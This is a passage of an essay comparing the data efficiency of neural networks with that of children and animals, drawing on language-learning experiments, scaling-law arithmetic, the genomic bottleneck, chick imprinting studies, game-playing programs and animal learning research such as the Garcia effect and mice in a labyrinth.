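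They split the video into still pictures and paired them with transcripts of the speech. One network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each piece of speech. Training made the two lists more similar when the picture and the words had occurred at the same time. If someone says "ball" in many different scenes and a ball is often in view, the list for the word gradually becomes more like the lists for pictures of balls.

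The researchers then showed the model four pictures and a word. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and did nearly as well as two models trained on far more data. It also recognised many of the objects in pictures that did not come from Sam's recordings. So a network with no built-in knowledge of words can learn some of their meanings from recordings of a small part of one child's life.

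But the model learned only some tens of words, all nouns for visible things. It did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than guessing on "hand" and "room", and Lake notes that the words that were easy for it were not the ones children learn most quickly. The experiment did not cover verbs, abstract words or grammar. Vong's team also supplied the speech as written words, so the model did not have to find the words in a stream of sound, which an infant must do.

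Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, asked what a network can learn from the speech alone. They used transcripts of head-camera videos from 20 English-speaking families with children aged six months to three years. Each family's transcripts contained between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million. The researchers trained separate models on each family's transcripts and on various mixtures, and tested them only on words that occurred in the recordings.

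A small GPT-2 model trained on one family's speech averaged 55% on a grammar test much like BLiMP. It scored 58% when trained on the family with the most speech and 67% when trained on all the families together. On a test of world knowledge it scored 50% in every case, no better than chance. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families sometimes differed by several points. The better ones tended to be trained on more varied speech, from families in which the child talked more, which fits studies of children's language development. The probabilities the models gave to individual words were related to the age at which children learn them, but predicted that age no better than word frequency did.

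Feng and colleagues suggest that conversation at home may not contain enough information about the wider world. A simpler explanation is that the models were trained on too little of it. At the rates Frank gives, a child hears between 3 and 30 million words in those two and a half years, so even the largest transcript contained at most about a quarter of what that child heard, and perhaps as little as 2%. Grammar scores, at least, rose steadily with each doubling of the data, and nobody has yet recorded everything that one child hears.

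### Sight, touch and conversation

Frank lists three possible reasons why children need so much less language than networks do. Children may start with evolved concepts of objects, people and events. They can connect words to what they see, hear and touch. They also learn by taking part in conversations, often with adults who simplify their speech. Frank warns that some of the gap may come from testing, because researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give language models hard tasks with no help.

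The second reason is that children learn from more than words, so perhaps researchers should count everything that reaches their senses. Patel estimates that this would add up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would then be only 150 to 1,500 times as many. This conversion is very rough, because researchers have not agreed on how many tokens a second of vision contains. One moment also usually looks almost the same as the next, so a billion tokens of sight may teach a child much less than a billion tokens of varied text.

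Patel also thinks the senses can't explain the difference, because people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in less language than the 200 million tokens he estimates for a typical adult. He cites no studies, though the general point is hardly controversial. It shows that neither sight nor hearing is necessary, but not that children could do without both, because a blind child still hears, touches things, moves about and talks to people, and a deaf child sees. Any of these may be enough to connect words with the world.

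Attempts to give networks such help have had little success so far. BabyLM had a track for models that learn from pictures as well as text, and in two years no entry beat the organisers' own models. Another track let a larger model act as a teacher. In the winning entry of 2025, the student model continued a story and the teacher scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. No model in that track did better than those in the Strict track, which learned from text alone. The organisers have since merged both tracks into the others.

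These failures are weak evidence about children. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a cup while a parent talks about it, and being scored for creativity is not much like having a conversation. Vong's experiment suggests that sight helps with at least some word meanings. Frank points out that the best collection of talk between children and adults is too small to train a large language model, and collections with video are even smaller. Until researchers have better recordings, they can't easily tell whether the networks lack the right data or the right way of learning from it.

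### Is children's input too poor to learn from?

Many linguists would expect a network to fail even with perfect recordings. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears are consistent with countless grammars, yet all children settle on much the same one. He concluded that children must start with knowledge that rules out most of the others. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

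The standard example is how English speakers form questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child could conclude that the first auxiliary verb (a word like "is" or "can") moves to the front, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. Both rules work for short sentences. For "The dog that can bark is hungry", the first rule gives "Can the dog that bark is hungry?" and the second gives "Is the dog that can bark hungry?" Children learn the second rule although they seldom hear sentences that would show which rule is correct.

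In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues conclude that language models are "useless for linguistics". They say that children can build grammatical structures without any relevant input, whereas the models need enormous amounts of text. They add that children, unlike language models, go through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them never use. They also cite experiments in which models learned English written backwards just as well as normal English, although no human language works like that. Other researchers found that models learn real English more easily than scrambled versions, and the two sides disagree about whether those versions were a fair test.

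One answer is to show that a network without built-in grammar can learn these structures from about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports some success with models from the 2024 BabyLM challenge, which had learned a wide variety of constructions, including hard cases that look the same on the surface. Models that represented these constructions better also tended to do better on the BabyLM tests.

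The networks do badly on the linguists' examples. Bazin and colleagues describe a transformer that learned from 9.6 million words of conversation with children and followed the main-clause rule for questions in only 26% of cases. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 models on up to 50 million words and tested them on the kinds of sentence linguists cite in this debate. The models scored 65% with 10 million words and 69% with 50 million. They did hardly better than guessing on questions, however much text they were trained on.

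Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which seems right. If one network without built-in grammar learned these structures from realistic input, it would refute the claim that no such learner could. A failure shows only that this particular network couldn't learn them, and what it lacked might be something more general than grammar, such as a wish to understand what other people mean.

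Premise 3 doesn't depend on what the ingredient is. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. A GPT-2 model trained on the same number of words can't reliably form a question. This comparison is more useful than the ratio of 150,000 because it concerns the same ability and the same amount of language.

### Would a larger network need less data?

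Larger models usually need less data to reach the same level, so perhaps a big enough network would learn as efficiently as a child. A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2022, in their work on a model called Chinchilla, allows a rough test:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained many models and found that α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 fitted the results.

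The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in parameters would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in data. In symbols, this "compute-optimal" point is where

α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ

The parameter penalty is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data penalty, and the two together are 1.82 times the data penalty. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter penalty disappears. The amount of data can then shrink from D to a smaller amount, D′, until the data penalty alone is as large as both penalties were before:

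B/D′ᵝ = 1.82 × B/Dᵝ

D/D′ = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large network would therefore need about 8.5 times less data to predict text equally well. Dividing the original ratio of 150,000 by 8.5 still leaves about 18,000. Patel makes the same argument, though he estimates a reduction of about ten times, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

One limit of the calculation is that it assumes the model is at the compute-optimal point. Companies often train small models on much more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run. The smallest version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. In the Chinchilla formula, its parameter penalty is about 2.08 times its data penalty, so with infinite parameters it could reach the same loss with 3.08^(1/0.28), or about 55, times less data. It would still need around 2,700 times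 as much language data as a child.

The formula also assumes that every token is new, but a network given only as many words as a child gets has to go over them repeatedly. Gülbahar and colleagues trained standard transformers with between 13 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words, going through the text ten times. Larger models fitted their training text better. But past a certain size, which depended on the test and the amount of data, they did worse on some language tests, most clearly when they had the least data. They had begun to memorise their text instead of learning general patterns. With ordinary training, a very large network might therefore reduce the amount of data needed by even less than the formula predicts.

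On the other hand, the formula describes only one way of training, and better methods could change it. It also compares models at the same loss, and a child doesn't need to predict web pages as well as Llama 3 does to speak well. The calculation is good evidence that just enlarging present models will not close the gap, but it sets no limit on what other networks could do.

### Better training on limited data

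Since large networks tend to memorise small amounts of text, researchers have looked for other ways to use more computation. Gülbahar and colleagues built transformers that pass each token through the same block of weights many times, which adds processing without adding parameters. With 10 million words, their model averaged 46.2% on three tests, against 45.1% for the best standard transformer. With 100 million words, one of their models with 404 million parameters did better on average than a standard one with 1.2 billion. They also describe work by Kim and colleagues, who keep the networks large but discourage large weights much more strongly than usual, then combine several separately trained networks.

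A gain of a few points on a test can correspond to a large reduction in the data a network needs. In Bazin and colleagues' comparison, a transformer from 2020 needed 100 million words to reach 80% on BLiMP, and ELC-BERT reached the same score in 2023 with 10 million. By this measure, a better design and training method reduced the data needed by about as much as infinitely many parameters would in the Chinchilla formula. Neither improving the design and training nor adding parameters has yet given a network a five-year-old's command of questions.

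## What evolution and earlier experience give an animal

The main reply to premise 3 is that evolution has already prepared a newborn animal to learn, whereas a network starts with random weights and training has to supply nearly everything in it. Counts of the words a child hears begin at birth, so they leave out evolution's contribution. It therefore seems unfair to compare a network's training data with what one animal experiences in its lifetime.

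### What newborn animals can do

Zador argued this in 2019 by pointing to animals that have had little time to learn. Squirrels only a few months old leap between trees, a colt walks on the day it is born, and newborn spiders can already hunt. Zador doubts that even a very clever learning method could produce these abilities from so little experience.

Deer mice are better evidence, because experimenters can separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise the young of another, the young still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

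Evolution would favour abilities that are present at birth. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month, and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

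Most behaviour is partly innate and partly learned. Young rats form place cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to map a space seems to be innate, but the map depends on where the rat lives.

Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution changes the genome over many generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. In the inner loop, learning changes an individual's synapses during its lifetime. An artificial network usually starts from random weights, so its training has to do what both loops do for an animal. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

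If he is right, the amount of data a network needs is only weak evidence against it as a model of an animal brain. But then most of its training doesn't correspond to anything that happens during an animal's life, which supports premise 4. Defenders can't both excuse the amount of data by appealing to evolution and present pretraining as a model of childhood.

### What fits in a genome

An animal can inherit only what its genome can carry, apart from what its parents and surroundings provide. Zador calculates how much information a complete list of the connections in a human brain would need. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 yes-or-no choices, or 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹. With 10¹⁴ synapses, listing the target of each one takes

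37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits:

2 × 3 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10⁹ bits

*Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc. The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long to fit, slightly less than the "six orders of magnitude" that Zador gives. Even at one bit per synapse, it would be about 17,000 times too long.

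The problem doesn't arise for very small brains. A table with one bit for every possible connection among the roundworm's 302 neurons needs about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. A worm could therefore inherit its entire wiring diagram, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

The genome of an animal with a large brain has to contain rules, because it has no room for a table of trained weights. Kimi K2's trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take up nearly 700 times as much space as the human genome provides. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. The genome can also determine how synapses change with experience and what the animal finds rewarding or painful.

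In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the genome's limited size to reject the idea that evolution was our pretraining. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from, while the equivalent of adjusting a network's weights still happens within a lifetime. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but it is about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point.

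The calculation rules out inherited weights in a human brain, but what we inherit could still save us a lot of data, because even a short rule can do that. For example, a few lines of code make a convolutional network apply the same weights everywhere in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

### Training a network through a bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. Zador was a co-author, as was Alexei Koulakov, also at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

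In one model, a large network performs a task and a much smaller one serves as its genome. The small network receives the labels of two neurons in the large network and computes the weight of the connection between them. Running it for every pair produces all the large network's weights.

The researchers trained the two networks in alternation. The large network learned the task for a short time, and the small network then learned to reproduce the resulting weights. Its imperfect copy became the large network's new starting point. They repeated this 500 times for reading handwritten digits.

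The digit network had 636,010 parameters, 322 times as many as the 1,973 in its genome. With weights from this genome and no further training, the network read 94% of new digits correctly, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network, it still read 79% correctly. Shuffling the weights reduced its score to the 10% expected from guessing, so their arrangement mattered. A network for recognising objects in colour photographs scored 76% before training with 92-fold compression, compared with 89% when fully trained. In BeamRider, an Atari video game, the untrained network played almost as well as a trained one with about 3,500-fold compression.

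These results weaken Patel's argument by showing that a genome too small to store a network's weights can still pass on most of the network's skill. But each network had only one task, and 3,500 is far below 600,000.

Shuvaev and colleagues found that the compressed network started at a higher score on the photographs but didn't learn any faster from there. It improved along the same curve as a network that had reached that score from random weights. Inheriting a skill for one task didn't always help with another. A network with a genome for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights. A genome for photographs did help with house numbers, cutting the training from about 20 passes through the data to one. The experiment is therefore a better model of the colt than of an animal that quickly learns something new.

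It isn't a realistic model of evolution either, because the small network learned directly from the trained weights, as if a parent's experience could change the genes it passes on. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the overall effect resembles ordinary natural selection.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to memory. A network receives a stream of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the last two digits contain an odd number of 1s, then the last three, and so on up to 40. It grows by adding copies of one module, and a small second network generates the connections between them. Each additional module of 80 neurons would otherwise add 6,400 weights to train, but with the second network the number of trained parameters hardly grows as the task gets harder. Hamidi and colleagues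 call this more efficient learning, but they measure efficiency by the number of parameters trained, not the number of examples, so their result doesn't answer premise 3.

### Chicks raised with a single object

Researchers can't control everything a human baby sees, but they can with chicks, which walk on their first day and don't need a parent to raise them. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 35 chicks from an earlier experiment by co-author Justin Wood.

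The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Newly hatched chicks imprint on such an object, becoming attached to it and staying near it. In the second week, one screen showed this object from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new, while the opposite screen showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks tended to spend more time with their own object even when they saw it from new angles, which could make it look less like its familiar view than the other object did.

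The researchers then built the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around inside them and trained networks on the pictures it took, without labels. To test the networks, they froze the weights and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using the networks' activity. Five training methods gave accuracies between 68.5% and 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that blocks backpropagation between different parts of the network also worked.

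The networks had an advantage in this test because the classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects in 11 of the 12 ranges of views. Part of the score came from the network's design, since an untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%. A four-layer network gives clearer evidence of learning, because its score rose from 52.5% before training to 77.2% after. The networks still did much better than chance when the classifier was trained on only one range of views. In a further test without labels, most of them reconstructed pictures of the familiar object more accurately than pictures of the new one.

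Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, had already run the comparison using transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about space than convolutional networks. Their transformers learned to give similar internal descriptions to pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of each other, and generally did as well as the chicks or better. The researchers concluded that transformers don't need more data than newborn animals to learn this task.

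The number of pictures roughly supports them. If a chick's brain takes in ten pictures a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it sees about 3 million in its first week. The networks had at most 80,000 different pictures. The transformers went through theirs 100 times, for a total of 8 million. They therefore needed more exposures than the chick, but the gap was far smaller than the 150,000-fold difference in language.

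Premise 3 therefore looks false for this one ability. The chicks also show that early experience matters. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed to recognise line drawings of them. Other experiments found that chicks don't develop normal object recognition if the object moves too fast or too jerkily in their first week. Some organisation of the visual system may even begin before an animal can see, because the retina produces its own activity. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) extends the comparison with networks to that stage.

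But the chicks did more than tell two objects apart. They moved around, chose what to look at and became attached to the object without any reward from the experimenters. The networks learned from pictures in a fixed order, and nothing led them to prefer either object. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) proposes a harder test, in which a machine in the chicks' chamber must develop both attachment and recognition. A genome can provide an instruction to find a certain kind of thing and learn what it looks like, and imprinting is a good example.

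### Playing games without familiar cues

Comparisons between people and networks in video games usually involve an adult with decades of experience and a network that starts with random weights. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much that experience helps. They made a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. They then changed its appearance but kept the rules and layout, and gave each version to 120 new players.

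| What the players saw | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All these cues removed together | 20 minutes |

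In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved almost at random. Many gave up, so the average probably understates how hard that version was.

A learning program played smaller versions of the game. It did about equally well with or without recognisable objects, because it started with no information about what a key was for. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network processes matching patterns the same way wherever they appear.

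Familiar cues therefore made people about 11 times faster, but the gap between people and the program was much larger. In a simple game that both could finish, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. With unfamiliar textures, people needed only 6,500. In the hardest version of the main game, the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found their own game extremely hard, though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if people had no earlier knowledge.

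Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program moving at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

Conversely, researchers can give a program human-like assumptions. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program that assumes a game consists of objects, that some of them pursue goals, and that things happen when objects touch. EMPA looks for the set of rules that best explains what has happened so far. It deliberately brings together kinds of objects that haven't yet touched, and it plans by simulating what would happen next.

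They compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games and measured efficiency as

(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the games. A standard deep network was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In one game with a key, a door and dangerous creatures, people and EMPA completed every level within 500 steps. The deep network took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

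EMPA shows that a learner with the right assumptions can be as quick as a person, but not that people learn the way EMPA does. Its assumptions also fit the games unusually well. The program receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to find them in a picture, and it writes its theories in the same language the games' designers used to write the rules.

### Two hours of Atari

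Some deep networks now learn games quickly without such help. EfficientZero and its successors learn a model of the game and use it to plan. The network predicts what each possible move would lead to, and the program searches these predictions for a good move. As the model improves, the program also uses it to learn again from earlier play.

Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, describes results from a standard test with 26 Atari games. A program gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, to learn each game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, had a median score of 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games.

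That is strong evidence that deep networks don't always need far more experience than people, especially since this one had never seen a game before. But its scores varied widely between games. It scored 62,000 in Asterix, where rewards are frequent, compared with a human score of 8,500. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for humans. Knoche thinks people do better in games like Private Eye largely because they already have ideas about what is worth exploring.

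Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might apply to AI, objects to counting only the hours of real play. In his comments on the essay, he uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned from 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest, he would consider the 40 million important. People can also go over events in their minds, but they hardly notice the world around them while they do. He argues that imagined experience mostly replaces real experience for a person, whereas a program can add as much of it as its computers allow.

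This is a good objection to treating EfficientZero as a model of a human player, but a weaker reply to premise 3, which is about the examples a learner has to get from the world.

### Driving, and the dispute of 2026

Driving is the most commonly cited comparison. A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's software has driven 10 billion under customers' supervision. He replies that before learning to drive, the teenager has spent almost two decades learning how objects move and what people are likely to do.

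Patel thinks that counting those years still leaves a difference of at least a thousandfold. A rough calculation supports this for Tesla but not for Waymo's real-world driving. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took about 330 million hours, or 3,700 times as long. Waymo's 200 million miles took about 6.7 million hours, or 74 times as long, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. These figures don't measure how much driving a network needs to reach a teenager's standard, because the companies want cars that can handle very rare situations and keep collecting data long after the cars can drive.

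Knoche adds that the network in a car has to be small. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, and smaller networks usually need more data.

He attributes the rest of the gap between people and networks to the brain's size, what people already know, planning with a learned model (which language models mostly lack), and engineers' habit of adding more text when they could get more out of the text they have. He concludes that nothing fundamental is missing, but that most ways to reduce the data needed will require more computation.

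In one of Knoche's examples, researchers trained a transformer on patterns that contained no language before training it on ordinary text. The patterns came from grids of cells that change according to simple random rules. The transformer learned the text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network without this preparation, and it also did better than one first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. The result supports his view that a useful starting point needn't contain knowledge of any particular subject, but the saving is tiny compared with the gap in language.

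Knoche also counts what children see. He estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12, roughly 15 times the information in the largest text collections used to train openly available models. Byrnes answers that a fair count would include the pictures and video used to train the networks, and he also makes Patel's point about blind people. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers another possible advantage children have, that they choose what to explore. In theory this could explain the whole gap, but the things children actually choose don't seem informative enough.

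Patel's best argument is that a pretrained model needs more data than an educated adult to learn a new skill, which it shouldn't if pretraining made up for evolution and childhood. He also cites robotics, where a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to handle complex, open-ended tasks. Knoche replies that a language model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt. Each is right about some cases, and how much data a new skill takes probably depends on how close it is to what the model already knows.

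Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data. He proposes instead giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program would learn to drive as well as a person this way, since a company would already have used one that could. He also rejects the idea that the brain is simply an enormous language model because, among other differences, brains keep learning throughout life and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

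Knoche agrees that some ideas are still missing. But he gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current hardware, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is still several hundred times as much practice as a teenager gets, and the program doesn't exist yet.

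## Fast and selective learning in animals

Premise 4 of Worden's argument is that animals learn quickly and selectively, and that large networks do not. Evolution and earlier experience may explain much of why animals need so few examples. "Animal-like" learning can mean four things: an animal may need only a few trials, learn about the few things that matter and ignore the rest, choose its own experience by deciding where to go and what to try, or transfer what it has learned to a new situation. An animal or a network can have one of these abilities without another.

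### Taste, illness and shock

A rat that drinks something sweet and then falls ill will avoid that taste, often after a single experience. John Garcia came across this in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where they had plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia suspected that the taste of the water was responsible, and the effect was much larger when he sweetened the water.

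Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats connect any cue with any punishment. Whenever a rat licked a spout, it tasted saccharin and set off a light and a noise. Some rats then got an electric shock, and others got a toxin or X-rays that made them ill. Later the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the light and noise but not the taste, and the sick rats did the opposite. If tastes were easier to learn about, the shocked rats would have avoided the taste too.

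According to Garcia (1981), several journals rejected the paper, so his team repeated the experiment with food pellets. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid a certain taste.

Domjan points out that the 1966 experiment had no control groups and used several training trials. Illness makes rats wary of new tastes for a while, and shock makes them wary of new sights and sounds, so temporary wariness might have produced the result. In 1981 Domjan and Van Miller ruled this out. They paired either a light or saccharin with either shock or illness, just once. The next day each of these rats received the other punishment without any cue, so that all had experienced both. When tested, the rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before shock and the saccharin if it had come before illness. They showed no sign of learning the other two combinations.

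Domjan's team found the same selectivity in one-day-old rat pups, which suggests that rats don't need to discover from earlier meals that tastes predict illness. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the team used the feel of cardboard in place of the light. The pups learned to avoid the taste only if the injection came immediately, whereas adult rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later. Selectivity is therefore separate from the ability to learn across a long delay. It is also a bias rather than an absolute limit, because under very different conditions rats can learn to avoid a taste that comes before a shock.

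### Bees and flowers

Bees also learn quickly. In *Colour as a backup for scent in the presence of olfactory noise*, bumblebees took an average of 17 to 21 flower visits to learn which scent or colour meant sugar. These averages include the visits used to test whether a bee had learned, which required it to take eight out of ten consecutive drinks from the right flowers.

Fast learning isn't always accurate. *The impact of landscape complexity and composition on honey bee visual learning* describes 934 honeybees that could choose between a yellow strip with sugar and a blue one without it. Just over 400 chose yellow on the first trial and just over 600 on the fifth, by which time they had almost stopped improving.

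### A night in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave mice free access to a dark maze for one night, with no training. Its corridor forked, each branch forked again, and so on through six levels to 64 dead ends. One dead end had a spout that gave a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. All ten thirsty mice found the spout within just over half an hour.

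After about ten drinks, the mice could travel efficiently from the entrance to the water, which takes six correct decisions in a row. Each junction offers three options, including turning back, so the information in the route is

6 × log₂3 ≈ 9.5 bits

For comparison, a bee that learns to extend its proboscis at a new odour after one pairing with sugar has learned at most one bit. The mice weren't just following a scent trail, because when the researchers turned the maze by 180 degrees, three out of four went to the water before visiting the place where such a trail would have led. The mice needed even less practice to learn the way out. With few exceptions, a mouse's first direct run home began at a dead end and passed through every level of the maze without a wrong turn.

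However, a mouse in this maze makes about 2,000 turning decisions an hour, so by its tenth reward it had seen a great deal of the maze and had far more than ten examples to learn from. Computer models in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) suggest that mice learn much of a similar labyrinth before they find any reward. Mutant mice that lacked both the neocortex and the hippocampus also learned the task, but later, because they explored less efficiently. Fast learning of this kind therefore doesn't strictly require the cortex, the part of the brain that researchers most often compare with deep networks.

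### Choosing what to experience

The mice in Rosenberg's maze largely decided for themselves what to learn about. Thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring rather than walking to the water or the exit, and mice that got no reward there spent 95%. They covered the dead ends about 1.7 times as efficiently as a mouse turning at random, mostly through simple habits such as not turning back and alternating left and right turns.

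Exploration can teach an animal things it will need later. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learned the shortest route to a shelter while exploring freely, before they faced any threat. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took between 3 and 18 days to master a maze, and those that explored more at first needed fewer days. This is only a correlation, and bolder mice might both explore more and learn faster.

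An experiment with rats gives better evidence that animals can affect how fast they learn. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) describes how Masís and colleagues trained rats to choose between two pictures. Rats that took longer over each choice reached a high rate of reward sooner than rats that answered quickly. The difference was even larger when the experimenters made the rats respond slowly or quickly, so responding slowly probably helped the rats learn faster.

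A language model has no influence over its pretraining data, because engineers choose the text in advance. But neural networks can also learn from the results of their own actions. EfficientZero, the program that learned Atari games from two hours of play, selected its own moves.

### Learning how to learn

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that got better at learning. A monkey chose between two objects, such as a cube and a cylinder, and only one earned a reward. After several trials with the same pair, Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. The monkey's first choice in each new problem was a guess, but the outcome showed which object earned the reward. A monkey that understood the task would choose the same object again if the guess had been right and switch if it had been wrong.

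At first the monkeys made little use of this information. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* gives their accuracy on the second trial as about 65% in early problems and about 98% after long practice. *Structure learning in action* distinguishes the structure the monkeys had learned (one object is always right and the other always wrong) from what they still had to find out in each problem (which object was right).

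An experimenter who saw only the last problem in a series would conclude that monkeys learn from a single trial, but one who counted every problem would conclude that they learn slowly. Researchers who compare animals with networks must also choose whether to count earlier learning, because a trained network can also learn a new task faster than an untrained one.

Practice in one maze doesn't transfer completely to the next. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes eight mice that ran four mazes in turn. In the last maze they completed many trials per session from the start, but in every maze they took unnecessary steps at first and had to learn its layout.

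### Two choices and ten thousand trials

Mice can also learn extremely slowly. In a common laboratory task, a mouse sees a pattern on the left or right of a screen and has to turn a small steering wheel accordingly. Learning this takes about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks, long enough for a wild mouse to grow from a newborn into a parent, and even then the mouse is right only about 85% of the time.

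Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, compares such tasks by how much information the animal learns. For two stimuli and two responses, an animal that answers correctly with probability p has learned

L = 2 × (1 + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)) bits

With p = 0.85, this is 0.78 bits, or about 0.00008 bits per trial. The mice in the labyrinth learned nearly one bit per reward, roughly 12,000 times as much. The labyrinth is the harder task, so complexity can't explain the difference. Meister finds that animals learn quickly when a task resembles something in their natural lives, such as feeding, escaping or finding their way, and slowly when it requires them to connect arbitrary events.

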